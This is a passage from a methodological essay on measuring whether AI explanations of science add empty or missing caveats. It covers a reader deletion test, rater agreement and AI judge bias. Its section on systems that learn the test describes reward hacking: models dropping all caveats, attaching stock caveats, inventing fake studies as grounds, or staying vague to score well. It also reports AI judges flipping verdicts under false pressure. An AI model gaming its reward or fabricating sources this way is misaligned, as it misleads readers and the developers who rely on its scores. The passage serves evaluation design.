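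The basic rates give a system credit for any caveat on an open claim, even an empty one, so the procedure also checks the grounds for caveats. Suppose this check confirms 140 of System A's 150 caveats on open claims, but only 100 of System B's 170. If an unconfirmed caveat counts as no caveat, the missed-doubt rates become 30% for A and 50% for B, and B loses its only advantage. Bakhshi tried to capture this difference from wording alone, using a ratio of genuine to performed markers.

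### The deletion test

A caveat could fail the check against the evidence and still do no harm, because readers skip it. To find out, researchers can take an explanation that a system wrote, delete one caveat, and randomly assign readers to see the text with or without it. Each reader states how likely the claim is to be true. This deletion test measures how much a particular system's caveats help or harm readers, whereas the experiment proposed earlier adds invented sentences to fixed explanations to learn how caveats work in general.

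Squared error is a convenient measure because, unlike the logarithm, it does not become infinite when a reader gives a true claim a probability of zero. If a reader's belief is b and the best available probability is q, the error is (b − q)². For a settled claim, q is very close to 1. For an open claim, researchers can use the experts' average estimate, or wait until someone answers the question. These beliefs are invented:

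| | Best probability | Belief without the caveat | Belief with it | Error without it | Error with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled claim, empty caveat | 1 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.006 | 0.068 |
| Open claim, grounded caveat | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.090 | 0.010 |

The empty caveat makes the error about ten times as large, while the grounded one removes most of it. The fall from 0.92 to 0.74 is illustrative, and average effects in experiments on science news suggest that a single clause would cause a much smaller change.

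Researchers should calculate the error for each reader before averaging, because very different sets of beliefs can have the same average. An average belief of 0.74 could mean that everyone has become a little less sure, or that three-quarters of readers still believe the claim at 0.92 while the rest have dropped to 0.20. If the claim is true, the average squared error is 0.068 when every reader is at 0.74 and 0.165 when readers are split this way.

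Some caveats pass one check and fail the other. "How changes in the Earth's orbit bring on ice ages is still in dispute" is true, but if it appears in an explanation of the seasons and makes readers doubt that the Earth's tilt causes them, their beliefs will become less accurate. The writer should move the sentence or say more clearly what is in dispute. An empty caveat that changes nobody's belief wastes a few words and may lead readers to ignore the next one.

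In a study by Liao and colleagues, four doctoral students read GPT-6-astra's polished paragraphs and its revisions for reviewers. They rated the authors' apparent certainty at 4.35 out of 5 for the polished versions and 3.38 for the revisions, and found the revisions harder to read. But they answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions. The questions were too easy to reveal any difference in understanding, so a deletion test needs questions that some readers get wrong.

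Deleting a caveat also shortens the text. When Liao and colleagues removed only the qualifications from revised paragraphs, AI reviewers lowered their overall scores by 0.41 points out of 10 when the cuts took out less than 15% of the words, and by 1.24 points when they took out more than 23%. Some of that drop may have come from lost content rather than lost caution. Replacing the caveat with a neutral fact, as in the experiment proposed earlier, would separate the two effects.

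Simulated readers would make the test much cheaper, but they are poorly suited to it. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) compares people's answers before and after reading science texts with those of a model simulating a reader. The model's answers were close to those of people who had read a news story or an abstract, but it showed too much knowledge before reading and answered "I don't know" too often after reading a tweet. A caveat that would confuse a real student about what causes the seasons may not affect a simulated student that already has the right explanation. Researchers could use simulated readers to pick out suspicious caveats, then test those on people.

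### Who decides what is settled

Ways of checking whether a claim is settled, such as consulting textbooks or IPCC assessments, work best in clear cases. If researchers keep only claims on which nearly all experts agree, the two rates are easier to defend, but they leave out the many less clear-cut claims, where it is hardest to know whether a caveat belongs. Researchers could include some of these claims and report them separately. They could also recompute the rates with stricter and looser rules for agreement. If System A beats System B under every rule, the exact cutoff matters less.

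Each item on the list has to be a precise statement. Amayuelas and colleagues include climate change among their political topics, and for that topic they prompt models to support or oppose environmental policies. People who accept all the science can disagree about such policies, so presenting both sides is fair. But it is settled that people have warmed the climate. An item labelled just "climate change" would cover both the policies and the settled claim, so a system could fail the test for presenting both sides of a policy debate.

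Caveats about the details of a settled claim cause similar trouble. A grounded caveat about how much the planet will warm shouldn't count as false doubt about whether people have warmed it. Raters will confuse the two less often if they have to write out the exact statement a caveat casts doubt on before they judge it. If a caveat doesn't specify a statement, as in "some questions remain", they should assume readers will apply it to the main claim, and they can check that assumption with the deletion test.

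### How far raters agree

Two raters can agree on almost every sentence and still disagree about which caveats are unsupported. In Liao and colleagues' study, two AI coders gave the same verdict on 97.2% of sentences. But most sentences contain no caveat, so they would have agreed on most of them anyway. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

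The coders' kappa was 0.66, which implies that they would have agreed on about 92% of sentences by chance. If they flagged sentences equally often, each flagged about 4%, and both flagged only about half of the sentences that either one flagged. Anyone who publishes a false-doubt rate should therefore report kappa as well as the percentage of agreement.

Rater errors also distort low rates more than high ones. Liao and colleagues planted sentences of known types in the paragraphs being coded. Their main coder flagged 97% of the unsupported qualifications, but also flagged 6% of the ordinary claims and genuine limitations. If a rater made errors at these rates when judging whole explanations, a true false-doubt rate of 5% would appear as 11%, while a true rate of 60% would appear as 61%. Researchers can plant sentences in the same way to measure their raters' errors, then correct the rates.

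An AI rater may also judge a caveat by the explanation's subject instead of its wording. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) used a model to rate the strength of claims in journal articles. The model rated claims strongest in the formal sciences and weakest in the humanities and social sciences. The study raises the possibility that models use the topic as a cue to certainty. One could test a rater by attaching the same empty caveat to explanations of settled claims in physics and in psychology. If the rater accepts the caveat more often in psychology, its verdicts depend partly on the field.

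Raters should reach their verdicts separately. *Jagged Judges* tested nine models as judges on several tasks, including the hedging scale. Across all the tasks, the models changed their verdicts only 2 to 9% of the time when the researchers repeated the question or altered it trivially. But when the researchers falsely told them that other reviewers disagreed, the models reversed 54% of their yes-or-no verdicts on hedging and moved 32% of their ratings on the five-point scale by two points or more. Letting AI raters discuss their disagreements could thus produce agreement without making the labels more accurate. It would be better to send the cases that split a panel of models to human experts, since judges in the study were most likely to change their verdicts on such cases.

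Even careful raters may differ on how strict to be. Amayuelas and colleagues had three AI judges grade whether pairs of political texts treated both sides equally. The share they graded as even-handed ranged from 86% to 97%, but they agreed on which topics were worst. Comparing two systems using the same raters is therefore likely to be more reliable than either system's rate alone.

### Systems that learn the test

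Models trained to improve a measure will learn shortcuts. If the reward depended only on the false-doubt rate, a model could drop every caveat, including those that patients and policymakers need. Including the missed-doubt rate prevents this, but a model could still score well by recognising the kinds of topic on the list and adding a stock caveat to the open ones. Developers should therefore test the model on new claims from fields that the training did not cover.

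Rewarding caveats that give a ground can also encourage a model to invent one. A made-up study looks more convincing than "scientists may still be debating this" and will probably do more damage. On a settled claim, the deletion test would catch the made-up study if it increased readers' error. On an open claim, it could move readers closer to the experts' estimate and so appear helpful. Only someone who looks for the study will discover that it doesn't exist, so the penalty for an invented ground should be larger than the penalty for omitting the caveat.

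A system can also avoid raising false doubt by being vague. Explaining the seasons by "the way the Earth moves round the Sun", for example, hardly makes a claim. Raters should therefore check that each answer states the claim on the list before they look for caveats.

The graders can also favour unsupported caveats. Liao and colleagues had a model remove only the unsupported qualifications from 144 revised paragraphs. Two AI reviewers scored the new versions an average of 0.82 points lower on a 10-point scale, although the doctoral students had found most of the qualifications they checked redundant. Reward models in earlier studies instead penalised "I'm not entirely sure", but they were scoring short answers, whereas these reviewers were assessing research papers, where overclaiming is a common fault. A developer who used such reviewers to train a system that explains science could unintentionally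 reward needless caveats. Liao and colleagues advise against using AI review scores for training or for selecting revisions unless someone has also checked the qualifications against the evidence.
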